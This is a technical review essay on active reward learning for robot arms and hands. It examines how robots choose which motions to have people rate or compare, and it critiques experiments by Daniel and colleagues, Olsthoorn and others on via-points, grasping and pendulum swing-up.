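In the simulated swing-up task, the pole is half a metre long with an evenly distributed mass of 10 kg, and the motor can exert at most 30 newton metres. Gravity would exert at most about 24.5 newton metres on such a pole, so the motor could lift it directly. Daniel and colleagues say it cannot, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Each batch had ten rollouts. The pole can swing up clockwise or counter-clockwise, so the researchers used a version of their policy search that maintains several solutions at once.

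EPD performed slightly better than PI with less than half as many ratings. This is the strongest result in EPD's favour, but two details of the set-up helped it. First, the group again used λ = 1.1 for PI, a low threshold that allows many questions, and they do not report testing whether a higher one would have worked as well. Second, the reward model's single feature was already the true return, so a few ratings were enough and PI's further requests were bound to be unnecessary.

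Olsthoorn, whose robot also had to find the right moment, used EPD without comparing it with other acquisition functions. Daniel and colleagues did not include a control in which the person rates the same number of randomly chosen rollouts. Their results show that EPD needs fewer ratings than PI, but not how much better either is than choosing at random.

### Choosing two motions to compare

When the person compares motions instead of rating them, the robot has to choose a pair. One popular method, volume removal, looks for a pair for which the robot can least predict the person's answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can fail badly, because the answer is perfectly unpredictable when the two motions are identical, so a pointless question gets the highest possible score. A milder version of the problem occurs when a robot learning how fast to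 move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

They propose choosing the pair with the greatest information gain:

I = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function)

H is entropy, the uncertainty of the answer in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how uncertain the answer would remain if the robot knew what the person wanted, averaged over the reward functions it considers possible. If the two motions are identical, both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero. If half of the possible reward functions clearly favour the first motion and the other half clearly favour the second, the first term is still one bit but the second is close to zero, so the gain is almost one bit. Volume removal gives these two questions the same score.

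When the robot has no idea which of two motions is better, it also learns more from the person's answer if the motions differ more in quality. In the model of comparisons described earlier, the answer yields about 0.2 bits if they differ by one standard deviation of the rating noise, and almost 0.9 bits if they differ by three. Larger differences are also easier for the person to judge, so the robot doesn't need a separate rule to spare the person effort.

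Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 random reward functions on each of four tasks, including driving and reaching among obstacles. On all four, learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal, and fewer answers were wrong, especially early on. They also tested both methods with people, 15 for two of the simulations and 12 for a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier, and in the two simulations they also preferred the motion the robot learned from those questions. The rewards were weighted sums of features, so these tests did not involve searching for an unknown point.

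### When a question costs more than it yields

The robot can use the same formula to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty c(Q), such as the time it takes to answer. The robot looks for the question with the highest I − c(Q) and stops asking if that value is negative.

The uncertainty threshold of Daniel and colleagues is nearly the same rule. A numerical rating with Gaussian errors provides log₂(σ/√β) bits about the return, where σ again includes the rating errors. Requiring σ/√β > λ therefore means asking only when the rating would provide more than log₂ λ bits, which is 0.38 bits at λ = 1.3 and 0.58 at λ = 1.5. But Daniel and colleagues apply the test to the motion that the acquisition function has picked, even if another would be more informative.

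Bıyık and colleagues present a proof that their rule is optimal, but the proof assumes that the sequence of questions is fixed in advance. A robot that chooses each question after hearing the previous answer can sometimes do better by continuing to ask. For example, a robot learning a hidden via-point with an unknown time might not know whether the second or third segment matters, or whether the target in that segment is on the left or right. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and each question carries a penalty of 0.6 bits.

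- Asking which segment matters yields 0.5 bits, if the person answers correctly 89% of the time.
- Asking "left or right?" about the second segment also yields 0.5 bits, because half of the time that segment is irrelevant and the person's answer is a coin toss.

If these are the only questions available, the robot stops at once under this rule. But after it has asked which segment matters, a question about left or right in that segment yields 0.89 bits. The two questions together yield 1.39 bits at a cost of 1.2, so asking both would have been worthwhile. A robot that has to find both a time and a place should therefore plan more than one question ahead, or keep asking for a while after the rule's stopping point.

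### Asking during the motion

The methods so far wait until a motion is over. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, let the robot interrupt itself and ask which of two actions it should take next. Before deployment, the robot learns how valuable each action is under many different tasks. During the motion, it keeps a probability for each task and updates these with every answer. A question's expected value of information is

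EVOI = E[max over a of Q(a | answer)] − max over a of Q(a)

where Q(a) is the value of action a averaged over the tasks that are still possible. The robot asks the question with the highest EVOI if it exceeds a threshold. (This version follows the verbal definition in the paper. The printed formula picks the best action separately for each task before averaging, which would make every question worth exactly zero.)

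EVOI measures how much an answer would improve the robot's behaviour, whereas EPD measures how much the answer would change it. In the example with three rollouts, raising the middle return from −0.04 to −0.01 gave a large divergence, but the third rollout was still the best. A robot that picked the best rollout would gain nothing from that answer, so EVOI would assign it no value. EPD suits a policy that averages over rollouts, but it also favours questions whose answers would only move the robot between equally good motions.

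Myers and colleagues tested the method with 22 people, who answered questions from a simulated car about how it should drive on a busy motorway. They compared the method with asking whenever the value of the best action was uncertain, and with asking at random moments.

| | EVOI | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
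| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |

The uncertainty method also repeated a question in consecutive steps about 8.5 times on average, while EVOI never did. Participants rated EVOI above the uncertainty method on all five survey questions, but only the difference shown in the table was statistically significant.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to push a block to a place that only a simulated expert knew. EVOI again got better results with fewer questions. This is close to the hidden via-point problem, except that the robot had already trained on a range of possible destinations and only had to find out which one applied. Asking mid-motion would also help with timing, because each answer refers to a known moment. But the person has to answer immediately, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that small differences between arm movements can be hard to judge.

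### What the questions tell the person

A person also draws conclusions from what the robot asks. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question may pair a low path that ends at the stack with a high path that never gets there, and the person then thinks the robot is still confused about stacking. The paper's method adds a term to the information gain that favours questions showing what the robot already knows, such as two paths at different heights that both end at the stack. In simulations and user studies, robots with this combined objective learned as efficiently as those that considered only information, and people understood better what the robot had learned. This matters for ratings because someone who believes the robot has forgotten the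 via-point may start grading more harshly.

### Newer ways to find good questions

Recent work has tried to widen the choice of questions. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, sample several reward functions that fit the answers so far and work out a good motion for each. Comparing these motions is informative because each would be right if its reward function were the true one. The method also varies the surroundings. A delivery robot cannot learn how a person weighs distance against safety on a map where the shortest route is also the safest, so the method generates a hypothetical map where the two conflict. *CRED* (2026) describes this as a loop in which the robot selects an environment, generates two motions in it, asks for a preference and updates its beliefs. A comparable step for the two-joint arm would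 be to vary the start and end positions, so that a path that is right in the second segment isn't automatically right in the third.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) allows for people ignoring some features when they compare two motions. Its model of the person has a separate attention value for each feature in each question, with zero meaning that the person ignored the feature. Before asking, the robot sets these values based on what it expects the person to attend to, then picks the question with the greatest information gain. To apply this to time segments, the robot could ask about two motions that differ noticeably in only one segment. The benefit depends on the robot guessing correctly, because if the person was looking at another segment, the model will attribute the answer to the wrong one.

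The robot can also ask about motions it has not yet made. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), it learns a model of which outcomes its policy parameters produce, a step that Daniel and colleagues considered too demanding. It uses this model both to construct questions and to find the final policy. The paper also tests randomly chosen questions, a control missing from the earlier experiments. In simulation, the reward model needed 958 random comparisons to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%. Choosing questions by information gain reduced this to 563, and the paper's own method, Boundary Lookahead, reduced it to 413. Noisier answers raised all the counts but increased the relative advantage of choosing questions over asking random ones. With Boundary Lookahead, a Gaussian process kept improving, while a weighted sum of features never reached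 10% error. The counts exclude the pairs with the smallest difference in return, for which the researchers could not reliably estimate when the error reached 10%. A robot near the end of its training produces mostly such pairs.

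## Simulated tests with an unknown point and an unknown plane

Olsthoorn ran three experiments on the simulated two-joint arm, testing both of his reward models in each. One model was a single Gaussian process trained on grades for whole motions, and the other used separate processes trained on grades for segments. In the first experiment, the robot had to find a via-point from the ratings. In the second, it also had to find a via-plane in the last of the four segments. The third repeated the second but added the variance of the hand's position to the features.

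In each round, the arm made five new rollouts, and the policy update also used five earlier ones with high returns. Olsthoorn's charts cover 50 rounds, or 250 new rollouts. He does not report how many rollouts each design needed, only that no experiment took more than 250. He ran twenty trials of each design with the programmed expert in the first experiment, and apparently as many in the other two. The human trials were single runs, and he did the rating himself.

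As a benchmark, Olsthoorn gave the same policy-learning algorithm the programmed return of every rollout, without using a reward model. A formula computed these returns, up to 250 of them, so the benchmark needed no human ratings. Without the formula, a person would have to rate every rollout.

In the table, the miss is the distance between the hand and the via-point at the set moment, and the plane error is the sum of squared deviations from the plane. The figures for the programmed expert and the benchmark are averages, with the standard deviation across trials after the ± sign. The ratings include those used to set up the reward model.

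| Task | Reward model | Rater | Miss (cm) | Plane error (10⁻³ m²) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Single | Programmed | 1.5 ± 1.21 | – | 20.5 ± 3.8 |
| Point | Separate | Programmed | 2.3 ± 2.08 | – | 40.35 ± 3.5 |
| Point | Single | Human | 0.9 | – | 25 |
| Point | Separate | Human | 0.68 | – | 42 |
| Point | None (benchmark) | – | 0.075 ± 0.049 | – | 0 |
| Point and plane | Single | Programmed | 4.18 ± 5.09 | 4.9 ± 5.7 | 45.05 ± 14.92 |
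| Point and plane | Separate | Programmed | 2.00 ± 1.14 | 8.3 ± 5.4 | 52.2 ± 9.35 |
| Point and plane | Single | Human | 0.62 | 2.8 | 41 |
| Point and plane | Separate | Human | 1.7 | 5.6 | 38 |
| Same, with variances | Single | Programmed | 2.79 ± 1.35 | 1.7 ± 1.6 | 49.5 ± 15.25 |
| Same, with variances | Separate | Programmed | 2.35 ± 1.45 | 1.0 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 7.65 |
| Same, with variances | Single | Human | 0.13 | 36.9 | 37 |
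| Same, with variances | Separate | Human | 1.67 | 10.0 | 59 |
| Point and plane | None (benchmark) | – | 1.68 ± 1.34 | 0.17 ± 0.19 | 0 |

### One hidden point

With the programmed expert, the single process left the hand an average of 1.5 cm from the point after about 20 ratings, compared with 2.3 cm after about 40 for the separate processes. Judging by the charts, the whole motion spans roughly half a metre, and the average miss at the start of learning was no more than about 8 cm.

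Olsthoorn concludes that the single process is the better choice for this task. The saving in ratings is many times larger than chance could explain, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. With twenty trials each and spreads this wide, the 0.8 cm difference has a standard error of about 0.5 cm, so a repeat of the experiment could well reverse it.

The separate processes needed more ratings because their set-up took 32, against 8 for the single process. After set-up, they needed only about 8 more, while the single process needed about 12. Setting up the four models with fewer ratings might therefore reverse the ranking, although models that start with less data would probably need more ratings later. After set-up, all the questions about segments concerned the second one, where the via-point was, so the rule for choosing questions worked here as Olsthoorn intended.

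The separate processes' functions peak at the via-point in the second segment and are flat elsewhere, but the segment grades had already indicated the right segment. The single process had to infer it from whole-motion grades. Its function has eight inputs, too many to plot, and Olsthoorn does not list the fitted length scales, which would show which segments had little effect on its predictions. The hand ended up near the point, which suggests that the process found the right segment.

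The benchmark missed by less than a millimetre on average, twenty times closer than the single process. Part of the gap probably comes from the features. If the via-time lies half a second from the middle of its segment, a hand that moves at 3 cm per second and has exactly the right mean position would miss the point by 1.5 cm, which is the average error of the single process. Rating noise and the rounded peak of the fitted function would add to the error.

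In all these trials the arm approached the point from above. Olsthoorn attributes this to the low end position and to features that contain only averages. But the benchmark's arm also came from above, and its return did not depend on averages. Since the true return does not depend on direction either, the motion controller's pull seems to be enough to produce the approach from above.

### A point and a plane

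The second task was harder for both designs, and the single process became much less reliable. Its average miss at the point rose to 4.18 cm, with a standard deviation of 5.09 cm. Since a distance can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average means that a few runs missed by far more than 4 cm. Olsthoorn's plot of the average path for this design includes only successful runs, which makes it look steadier than it was. He does not say how many runs failed or what counted as failure.

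The separate processes came closer to the point (2.00 cm against 4.18 cm), but the single process followed the plane more closely (4.9 against 8.3), which contradicts his statement that the separate processes did better on both objectives. Each difference is a little under two standard errors, so twenty trials aren't enough to establish either. There is stronger evidence that the separate processes gave steadier results at the point and required fewer questions once learning had started (about 20 against 37). With the set-up ratings included, however, they required more in total.

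With the plane added, the benchmark's average miss at the point rose from 0.075 to 1.68 cm, although it still received the programmed return for every rollout. The separate processes were only 0.3 cm worse, which is within the noise, so the reward model was no longer the main source of error at the point. Either the policy search did not satisfy both objectives within 250 rollouts, or the weights in the true return favoured the plane. It is hard to tell which because Olsthoorn does not print the weights.

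The benchmark did much better on the plane. Olsthoorn describes the difference as an order of magnitude, and the sums of squares do differ by factors of about 29 and 49. Their square roots show that the typical distance from the plane was about five times the benchmark's for the single process and seven times for the separate ones.

### Adding the variances

With the programmed expert, including the variances reduced the plane error to about a third for the single process and an eighth for the separate processes, but required two to four more ratings on average. This is the clearest improvement in the thesis. It agrees with the earlier algebra, in which the mean and variance together determine the true return for a plane that fills a segment.

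Olsthoorn adds that the misses at the point also shrank, but this is true only of the single process. Its average miss fell from 4.18 to 2.79 cm, while the average for the separate processes rose slightly, from 2.00 to 2.35 cm. Chance could explain either change. But the single process's spread also fell, from 5.09 to 1.35 cm, which suggests that the very bad runs had mostly disappeared.

They disappeared even though the single process, now with sixteen inputs, predicted returns less accurately than before.

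### The human trials

In the first experiment, Olsthoorn's ratings led to smaller misses than the programmed ones, 0.9 cm for the single process and 0.68 cm for the separate processes. He concludes that a human expert can create a better return function than the programmed formula by rewarding accuracy near the target more steeply. He may be right, but both results are within one standard deviation of the programmed average, so a programmed trial could easily have done as well by chance.

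Other differences also complicate the comparison. Olsthoorn expected his own ratings to be noisier, so he raised the threshold that a question had to clear before the robot asked it. He writes that the number of questions would otherwise have risen significantly. He also says that the two trials with point and plane went "exceptionally well" and that other trials did not, but the thesis gives no figures for those others. The human results therefore show what the method can achieve when trials go well and its author gives the ratings, but not what a user should expect.

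One trial had a smaller error at the point than the benchmark, 0.62 cm compared with 1.68 cm, but its plane error was sixteen times the benchmark's. The two solutions balance the objectives differently, so the smaller point error does not mean that 41 ratings carry more information than the formula.

With the variances included, the results favoured the point over the plane even more. The single process missed the point by only 1.3 mm, the smallest miss in any rated trial, but its plane error was thirteen times larger than in the human trial without variances. Olsthoorn treats this as a drop in performance and attributes it to the difficulty of rating flatness. The results would also fit a rater whose grades had come to depend almost entirely on the point, and one trial isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

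The human trials also exposed a fault in how the robot chose which segments to ask about. In the second experiment, it asked only about the last segment for the first half of the learning phase, then switched to the second segment. In the third experiment, it asked mostly about the second segment and so learned the plane in the last segment less well. While rating, Olsthoorn noticed that the robot often skipped the segments he thought needed the most work. He concludes that the selection rule did not achieve its purpose, because it tends to settle on one segment and ignore others, and that the ignored segments are always those with low rating values.

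This is the preference, described earlier, for segments with a wide range of grades. The rule treats a segment that has received only low grades as unimportant, and without further questions that does not change. This preference was harmless in the programmed via-point trials because only one segment mattered.

Olsthoorn proposes three remedies. The robot could ask about a few random segments, the expert could assign a weight to each segment, or the expert could interrupt and choose a segment to rate. Random questions seem the most promising, because they would occasionally test a neglected segment without requiring anything new from the rater. Weights would bring back the tuning that ratings were supposed to replace. Olsthoorn warns that an expert who interrupts too early may waste ratings on motions the robot would soon have improved anyway.

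### Did the robot learn the task or only satisfy the reward model?

A policy that earns high predicted returns may have learned the task or found motions that the reward model overrates. To tell these apart, Olsthoorn ran the current policy once per round without exploration noise and calculated the motion's true return from the formula, without rating noise. He plotted the true return next to the predicted one.

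If both curves rise, the robot is learning the task. If the predicted return rises while the true return stays low, the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model. If both stay low, the reward model may be sound but the policy search has not found a good motion yet. Since zero is the perfect score, any prediction above zero is an overestimate. The validation run has to be free of noise because the noise in ordinary rollouts would make it hard to tell a bad policy from a good one that met a bad disturbance.

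In the first experiment the two curves came reasonably close, but a gap remained. The policy update depends only on differences between rollouts, so the size of the gap is a poor test of the reward model, and its ranking of the rollouts is a better one.

An example with his update rule shows how far the two tests can diverge. Suppose a batch contains five rollouts with true returns of −0.06, −0.05, −0.04, −0.02 and −0.01. With accurate predictions, the best rollout gets a weight of 0.88 in the policy update. The table compares three models that make different errors.

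| Error in the predictions | Average error | Pairs in the right order | Weight of the truly best rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.03 too high | 0.030 | 10 of 10 | 0.88 |
| Two worst rollouts swapped | 0.004 | 9 of 10 | 0.88 |
| Two best rollouts swapped | 0.004 | 9 of 10 | 0.12 |

The first model has by far the largest error but leaves the policy update unchanged. The other two have the same small error and the same number of correctly ordered pairs, yet only the last one moves the policy towards the wrong rollout. This mismatch between error and policy update could also explain why the single process with variances produced better motions despite worse predictions, though Olsthoorn does not report rankings that would confirm it.

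*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) also compares a learned reward with the true one by how they rank a set of trajectories. Training a policy on the learned reward and measuring its true performance would take too many resources for the tasks in that paper. It would also test less of the reward function, because a policy's performance depends on the motions ranked highest, while a ranking covers all of them. The ranking comparison requires a large and diverse set of trajectories.

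An experimenter could feasibly run both tests on the two-joint arm. A diverse set of motions would be especially useful for testing the timing, because it could include motions that are right in one segment and wrong in another. These would expose a model that relies on the wrong segment. Olsthoorn's validation runs contain few such motions, since they only follow the policy as it improves.

Rankings can replace absolute values during training as well. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) takes one trajectory from each rating level, orders them by predicted return, and penalizes the squared difference between each trajectory's rating level and its predicted rank. Any reward function that puts the levels in the right order has a loss of zero, whatever its scale. For a reward learned this way, the gap between Olsthoorn's two curves would have no meaning.

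The last two rows of the table show the weakness of simply counting correct pairs, which treats all wrong rankings as equal even though they affect policy learning differently. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes the same criticism of ranking accuracy, the main measure for the language-model reward models that developers train on human preferences. For Olsthoorn's update rule, an experimenter could count errors among the best few rollouts separately, or directly compare the weights that the predicted and true returns produce.

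Ranking accuracy does have the advantage of needing only human judgements, not a true return. That would help with the human trials, where Olsthoorn had no formula for what he wanted, so he plotted the model's predictions against his own ratings. The predictions were usually higher than the ratings, which he attributes to noise in the rated rollouts, because the predictions were for motions without noise. But the model had also been trained on those same ratings. A fairer test would be to keep a few pairs of motions out of training, have the expert say which motion in each pair is better, and check whether the model ranks them the same way.

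### Ratings compared with demonstrations

None of Olsthoorn's experiments compares ratings with another way of teaching. Daniel and colleagues compared ratings with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a via-point task. This method looks for the reward function R that best explains a set of demonstrations. It assumes that a demonstrator produces a motion τ with a probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), so good motions are more likely but imperfect ones still occur.

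The tests used one task with one via-point and another with two, each with 20 motion parameters to learn. An interaction was a rating for active reward learning and a complete demonstration for the other method. The figures are the average scores of the best policy reached, with standard deviations.

| Task and method | 5 interactions | 10 interactions | 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point, ratings | 995 ± 2.48 | 999 ± 0.25 | 999 ± 0.25 |
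| One point, demonstrations | 983 ± 3.31 | 977 ± 6.33 | 984 ± 3.04 |
| Two points, ratings | 970 ± 13.1 | 998 ± 1.13 | 999 ± 0.17 |
| Two points, demonstrations | 994 ± 1.88 | 996 ± 0.48 | 996 ± 0.56 |

With one point, ratings did better than demonstrations throughout. With two points, demonstrations were clearly ahead after five interactions, but ratings were ahead by ten. Daniel and colleagues fairly describe their results as competitive, and stress that their method did not need demonstrations.

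The two methods started with different information. The demonstrations were imperfect but passed within 0.1 units of the via-point, so they already showed roughly where the hand had to go. Several demonstrations together can also show when, since they would agree near the set time and could differ elsewhere. This would explain why demonstrations led early in the test with two points, where the other method had to locate both from five ratings. The ratings came without any example of a good motion. But if the reward model's features contained the goal, a possibility raised earlier, we can learn little from the comparison about finding a hidden point.

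The scores for demonstrations are also puzzling. If the group used the reaching task's scale, which deducts 100 points per unit of distance, demonstrations within 0.1 units would score at least 990. Yet with one point, the policies learned from them scored only 977 to 984, and quadrupling the number of demonstrations made almost no difference. The policies also scored higher on the harder task with two points. Daniel and colleagues do not explain this. Something other than the number of demonstrations must have limited the method, perhaps the features or the quality of the examples, and a better set-up might have closed the gap.

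In another test with one via-point, the group replaced their usual policy search with a Bayesian policy gradient method, which uses a Gaussian process to estimate the direction in which to change the policy. Both versions learned the task within the 1,000 rollouts and 12 ratings shown on the chart. Olsthoorn's robot needed more ratings but at most a quarter as many rollouts. The tasks and features differ too much to tell whether it needed more ratings because the goal was hidden.

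### Limits of the thesis evidence

Olsthoorn's results come from one master's thesis and one simulated arm. The task has few dimensions, and the simulation leaves out the contact forces and wear of a physical robot.

The experiments also seem to use the same via-point and plane throughout. The twenty trials differ in their random noise, so they show how reliably the method finds this point, but not how well it finds others. Olsthoorn fixed the segment boundaries in advance. A via-time near a boundary or a plane that straddles two segments would be a harder test.

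The thesis does not compare its method with ordinary active reward learning that uses the same features averaged over the whole motion. That baseline would probably fail because it lacks information about timing, but without the comparison it is impossible to tell how much of the result is due to the segments and how much to the motion controller, which already moves the hand smoothly from the right start to the right end.

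Olsthoorn concludes that the robot learned its tasks with reasonable accuracy and a practical number of ratings, "rarely exceeding 50 queries". The results support this well for the single via-point, but for the point and plane, the separate processes needed more than 50 ratings on average in both programmed experiments, and 59 in one of the human trials. A miss of two centimetres may be reasonable for steering around an obstacle, but hardly for the insertion task that Olsthoorn gives as a possible use.

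Several of these gaps would take little work to fill, because Olsthoorn published his code and the programmed expert can rate any number of motions. An experimenter could move the via-time in small steps from the middle of a segment to its edge, with and without segmentation, to measure how much the fixed boundaries reduce accuracy.

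## Tests on physical robots

Olsthoorn tested his method only in simulation, where he could check what the robot had learned against a formula. Daniel and colleagues had already run active reward learning on two physical robots, a hand that had to lift a box and a motor that had to swing up a heavy pole. They had no formula for a good grasp, so the hand learned what a good grasp was from a person's ratings.

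### Lifting a box without seeing it

The five-fingered hand was mounted on a seven-joint arm, and the policy controlled the hand's 15 joints. The robot had no camera, no model of the object and no measurement of where its fingers touched it. It calculated the force at each fingertip from the torques in the joints, and the reward model received only the magnitudes of these forces. The object was a cardboard box, 7.5 by 5.5 by 2 cm, containing two metal bars that together weighed 350 g. With the bars inside, the robot could not succeed by using a very unstable grasp or by squashing the cardboard.

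The box also had to keep its original orientation. Like Olsthoorn's via-point, this was hidden from the robot, which had no sensor for it. The person could see the orientation, but could tell the reward model about it only through the ratings (from −1000 to +1000). Olsthoorn's features directly describe what matters, the position of the hand, whereas fingertip forces are only indirectly related to a box's orientation. The model had to learn which patterns of force went with a box that had stayed straight.

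The group ran three trials, each with ten rounds of 15 grasps. The robot learned a successful grasp in all three, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. In total, the person rated 45 of 450 grasps.

Six ratings are far too few to map how the reward depends on the forces in several fingers. But the policy search only takes small steps, so the model mainly has to rank 15 fairly similar grasps in each round. The robot used probability of improvement, the acquisition function that had needed the fewest ratings in simulation. The group also set a high uncertainty threshold for requesting ratings, λ = 3. By the earlier formula, the robot asked only if the answer would provide more than log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Daniel and colleagues write that they based the settings on the simulated reaching task, but they don't explain why they chose λ = 3 when performance there had started to degrade at λ = 2.

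A physical robot adds a source of error that a simulation can avoid. The robot repeats a grasp before the person rates it, and a shaky grasp may turn out differently the second time. If the algorithm pairs the rating with the forces from the first attempt, the difference adds noise to the ratings.

### The broken thumb

In the third trial, the grasps improved quickly at first but got worse after about 80 attempts, because the last joint of the thumb had malfunctioned. The robot could no longer produce the forces that had received good ratings. The policy search moved on to grasps whose forces were unlike any the person had rated. A Gaussian process is most uncertain far from its data, so these grasps cleared the threshold and the robot suddenly asked for many more ratings. It then found a different way to hold the box.

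The requests increased because the forces were unfamiliar, not because the algorithm detected a fault. They would have increased in the same way if someone had swapped the box for a different object. This is useful because nobody has to anticipate what might go wrong, but it depends on the features. A fault that made the box turn without changing the fingertip forces would not have triggered any requests.

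Daniel and colleagues conclude that their approach is robust to sudden changes such as a mechanical failure, but one accidental failure is weak evidence for this. They also had no comparison, because the thumb did not fail while the robot was learning from a hand-written reward. Such a reward would have kept scoring the new grasps without any ratings, and the policy search might have recovered just as well.

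### A hand-written reward for the same hand

For comparison, the group also trained the hand with a reward they wrote themselves, which aimed for a set total force over all the fingers. By the end of the first two trials, the robot picked up the box reliably. At the end of the third, it succeeded in 10 of 15 grasps, and the group expected that more rounds would have made it reliable too. The robot lifted the box nearly as well with this reward as with the ratings, but the box did not keep its orientation.

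Grasps that spread the force differently can have the same total force. Suppose the target is 12 newtons. In one grasp, the thumb presses with 6 newtons against four fingers that press with 1.5 newtons each. In another, only the thumb and index finger press, with 6 newtons each. Both grasps get a perfect score, and with ordinary friction both would lift the box, which weighs about 3.4 newtons. But in the second grasp the box can pivot around the line between the two fingertips. The reward model received the forces separately, so a few low ratings for a tilted box could teach it to score the second pattern lower.

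The group call the hand-written reward "naive", and it does leave out orientation, which is half the task. As expected, the comparison shows that a reward that accounts for orientation produces better-oriented grasps than one that ignores it. It does not show that an engineer would have failed to write a good reward. After seeing the box turn, an engineer could have set a target for each finger or added a camera to measure the tilt. In a fairer test, the engineer would watch as many grasps as the rater did, between 6 and 27, and could revise the formula after each one.

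The group would probably reply that this revising is the work that ratings are meant to save. Measuring the saving would require comparing the engineer's time with the rater's, and neither paper reports that comparison.

The two papers also word the result differently. Daniel and colleagues conclude in 2014 that the learned reward "outperforms naive hand coded reward functions", and in 2015 that it "can outperform hand-coded reward functions". The word "can" makes the later claim more cautious, but the 2015 conclusion does not mention that the group tested only one hand-coded formula on this task and considered it naive.

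### From the box to a pestle

The group then gave the robot a wooden pestle, 18 cm long and thicker at one end. They reused the ratings from the first trial with the box and added no new ones. The robot had to find new joint positions because the pestle has a different shape, but it could use the same reward model to score the resulting forces. It learned to grasp the pestle reliably.

The group writes that it used only the person's ratings from that trial. If so, the reward model for the pestle was based on six ratings, all for a different object. It could transfer to the pestle because its features describe the fingertips and not the box, whereas a reward model for Olsthoorn's via-point is tied to one place.

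This was a single trial with one object, a pestle that the group chose to be similar in size to the box. They do not give its weight, although a much heavier object would need larger forces than any the person had rated highly. They report a "robust grasp" but do not discuss whether the pestle kept its orientation, the requirement that distinguished the ratings from the hand-written reward. A target for total force would also carry over to a new object without new ratings. To show that the learned reward transfers better, the group would have had to train the robot on the pestle with both the learned and the hand-written reward.

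### Swinging up a real pendulum

On the second robot, a motor had to swing a one-metre, 10 kg pole from hanging to upright. One feature was the pole's distance from upright, summed over the motion, as in the simulated version. The group added a second feature, the pole's energy, also summed over the motion.

The energy helps early on, when no attempt gets the pole to the top. An attempt that swings the pole back first may then be no better on distance than one that pushes straight up and stalls, but their energies can differ. More energy isn't always better, since some of the simulated solutions overshot the top before settling there. The best value is therefore somewhere in the middle, and the model had to learn it from the ratings, much as it would the coordinate of a hidden via-point.

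The robot learned to swing up the pole in all three trials, with about eight ratings on average. In the third trial it used two preparatory swings instead of one. The group used expected policy divergence to choose the questions and did not compare it with another method on the real robot.

The printed formula for the energy seems to contain a mistake. Its potential term omits gravity, and it is zero when the pole is upright and largest when the pole hangs down, the reverse of real potential energy. If the robot did use this version, the ratings apparently compensated for the error, since a Gaussian process can learn from a physically incorrect feature as long as the feature varies with what the person cares about.

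The group also didn't compare human ratings with a hand-written reward on the pendulum. They measured success by the summed distance from upright, and the robot could have used that number as its reward instead of human ratings. These trials show that the method works on a real machine with few ratings, but they don't show that the robot needed the ratings.

### Authors as raters

In every physical experiment, the raters were among the paper's authors. They knew how the method would use their ratings and had chosen the features with the task in mind.

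There were also few trials. A method that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three about one time in twenty. The same is true of the pendulum trials.

After the experiments, Daniel and colleagues scored how well each grasp had succeeded. A grasp scored −1 if the hand did not lift the box or if the box slipped when someone disturbed it slightly, 0 if the grasp was stable but the box had turned, and +1 if it was stable and the box had not turned. The categories are sensible, and the robot never received these scores. But the group do not say how strong the disturbance was or how far a box could tilt before it counted as turned. They also do not mention hiding from the scorer which reward had produced each grasp. This matters most for the comparison with the hand-written reward, because that result consisted entirely of a difference between scores of 0 and +1.

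The physical experiments support the claim that ratings can teach a robot a requirement it was not told. They do not support the claim that ratings can teach it when to act, because the forces in the grasping task describe a completed grasp and the features in the pendulum task are sums over the whole motion.

### Handovers and golf shots judged by other people

Later researchers had other people judge physical robots, mostly with comparisons or rankings. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, taught an arm to hand a water bottle to someone standing still or walking past. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, had people teach an arm how to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon. Bıyık and colleagues' mini-golf robot was also physical. None of the three studies reports a success rate.

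| Study | Who judged | Judgements | What the robot had | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kupcsik and colleagues | "A small number of people" | A rating from 1 to 10 or a comparison after each handover | A hand-tuned controller with seven adjustable settings | Estimated rating rose from 6.8 to about 8 |
| Bıyık and colleagues | 10 recruited participants | 15 comparisons each | Control of shot speed and angle, but no target locations or scores | Participants gave the final shot 6.9 out of 9 |
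| Dennler and colleagues | 14 university students | Rankings of three motions at a time | 1,000 sampled handover motions | Participants scored the robot's adaptation at 5.2 on a scale from 0 to 8 |

The bottle handover is the closest to the Darmstadt experiments, because it used numerical ratings, a Gaussian process and a version of the same policy search. The reward model predicted the rating directly from the seven settings and the speed of the person's hand, without features of the motion. Daniel and colleagues had found that direct prediction did poorly with 100 parameters, but seven are few enough for it to work. Direct prediction also let the algorithm score settings the robot had never tried. The researchers collected 40 handovers before the first update and ten before each later one, and they repeated the process five times.

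One of the seven settings controlled when the robot let go. Before learning, the fingers began to open when the person pulled with a force equal to half the bottle's weight. After learning, they waited for at least 0.8 times the weight. People disliked handovers in which the robot held on too long, and for a person standing still the best ones took between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. The robot thus learned something about timing from human judgements. But force, not elapsed time, triggered the release, and the designers had already made that force an adjustable setting, so the robot didn't have to discover which part of the motion mattered.

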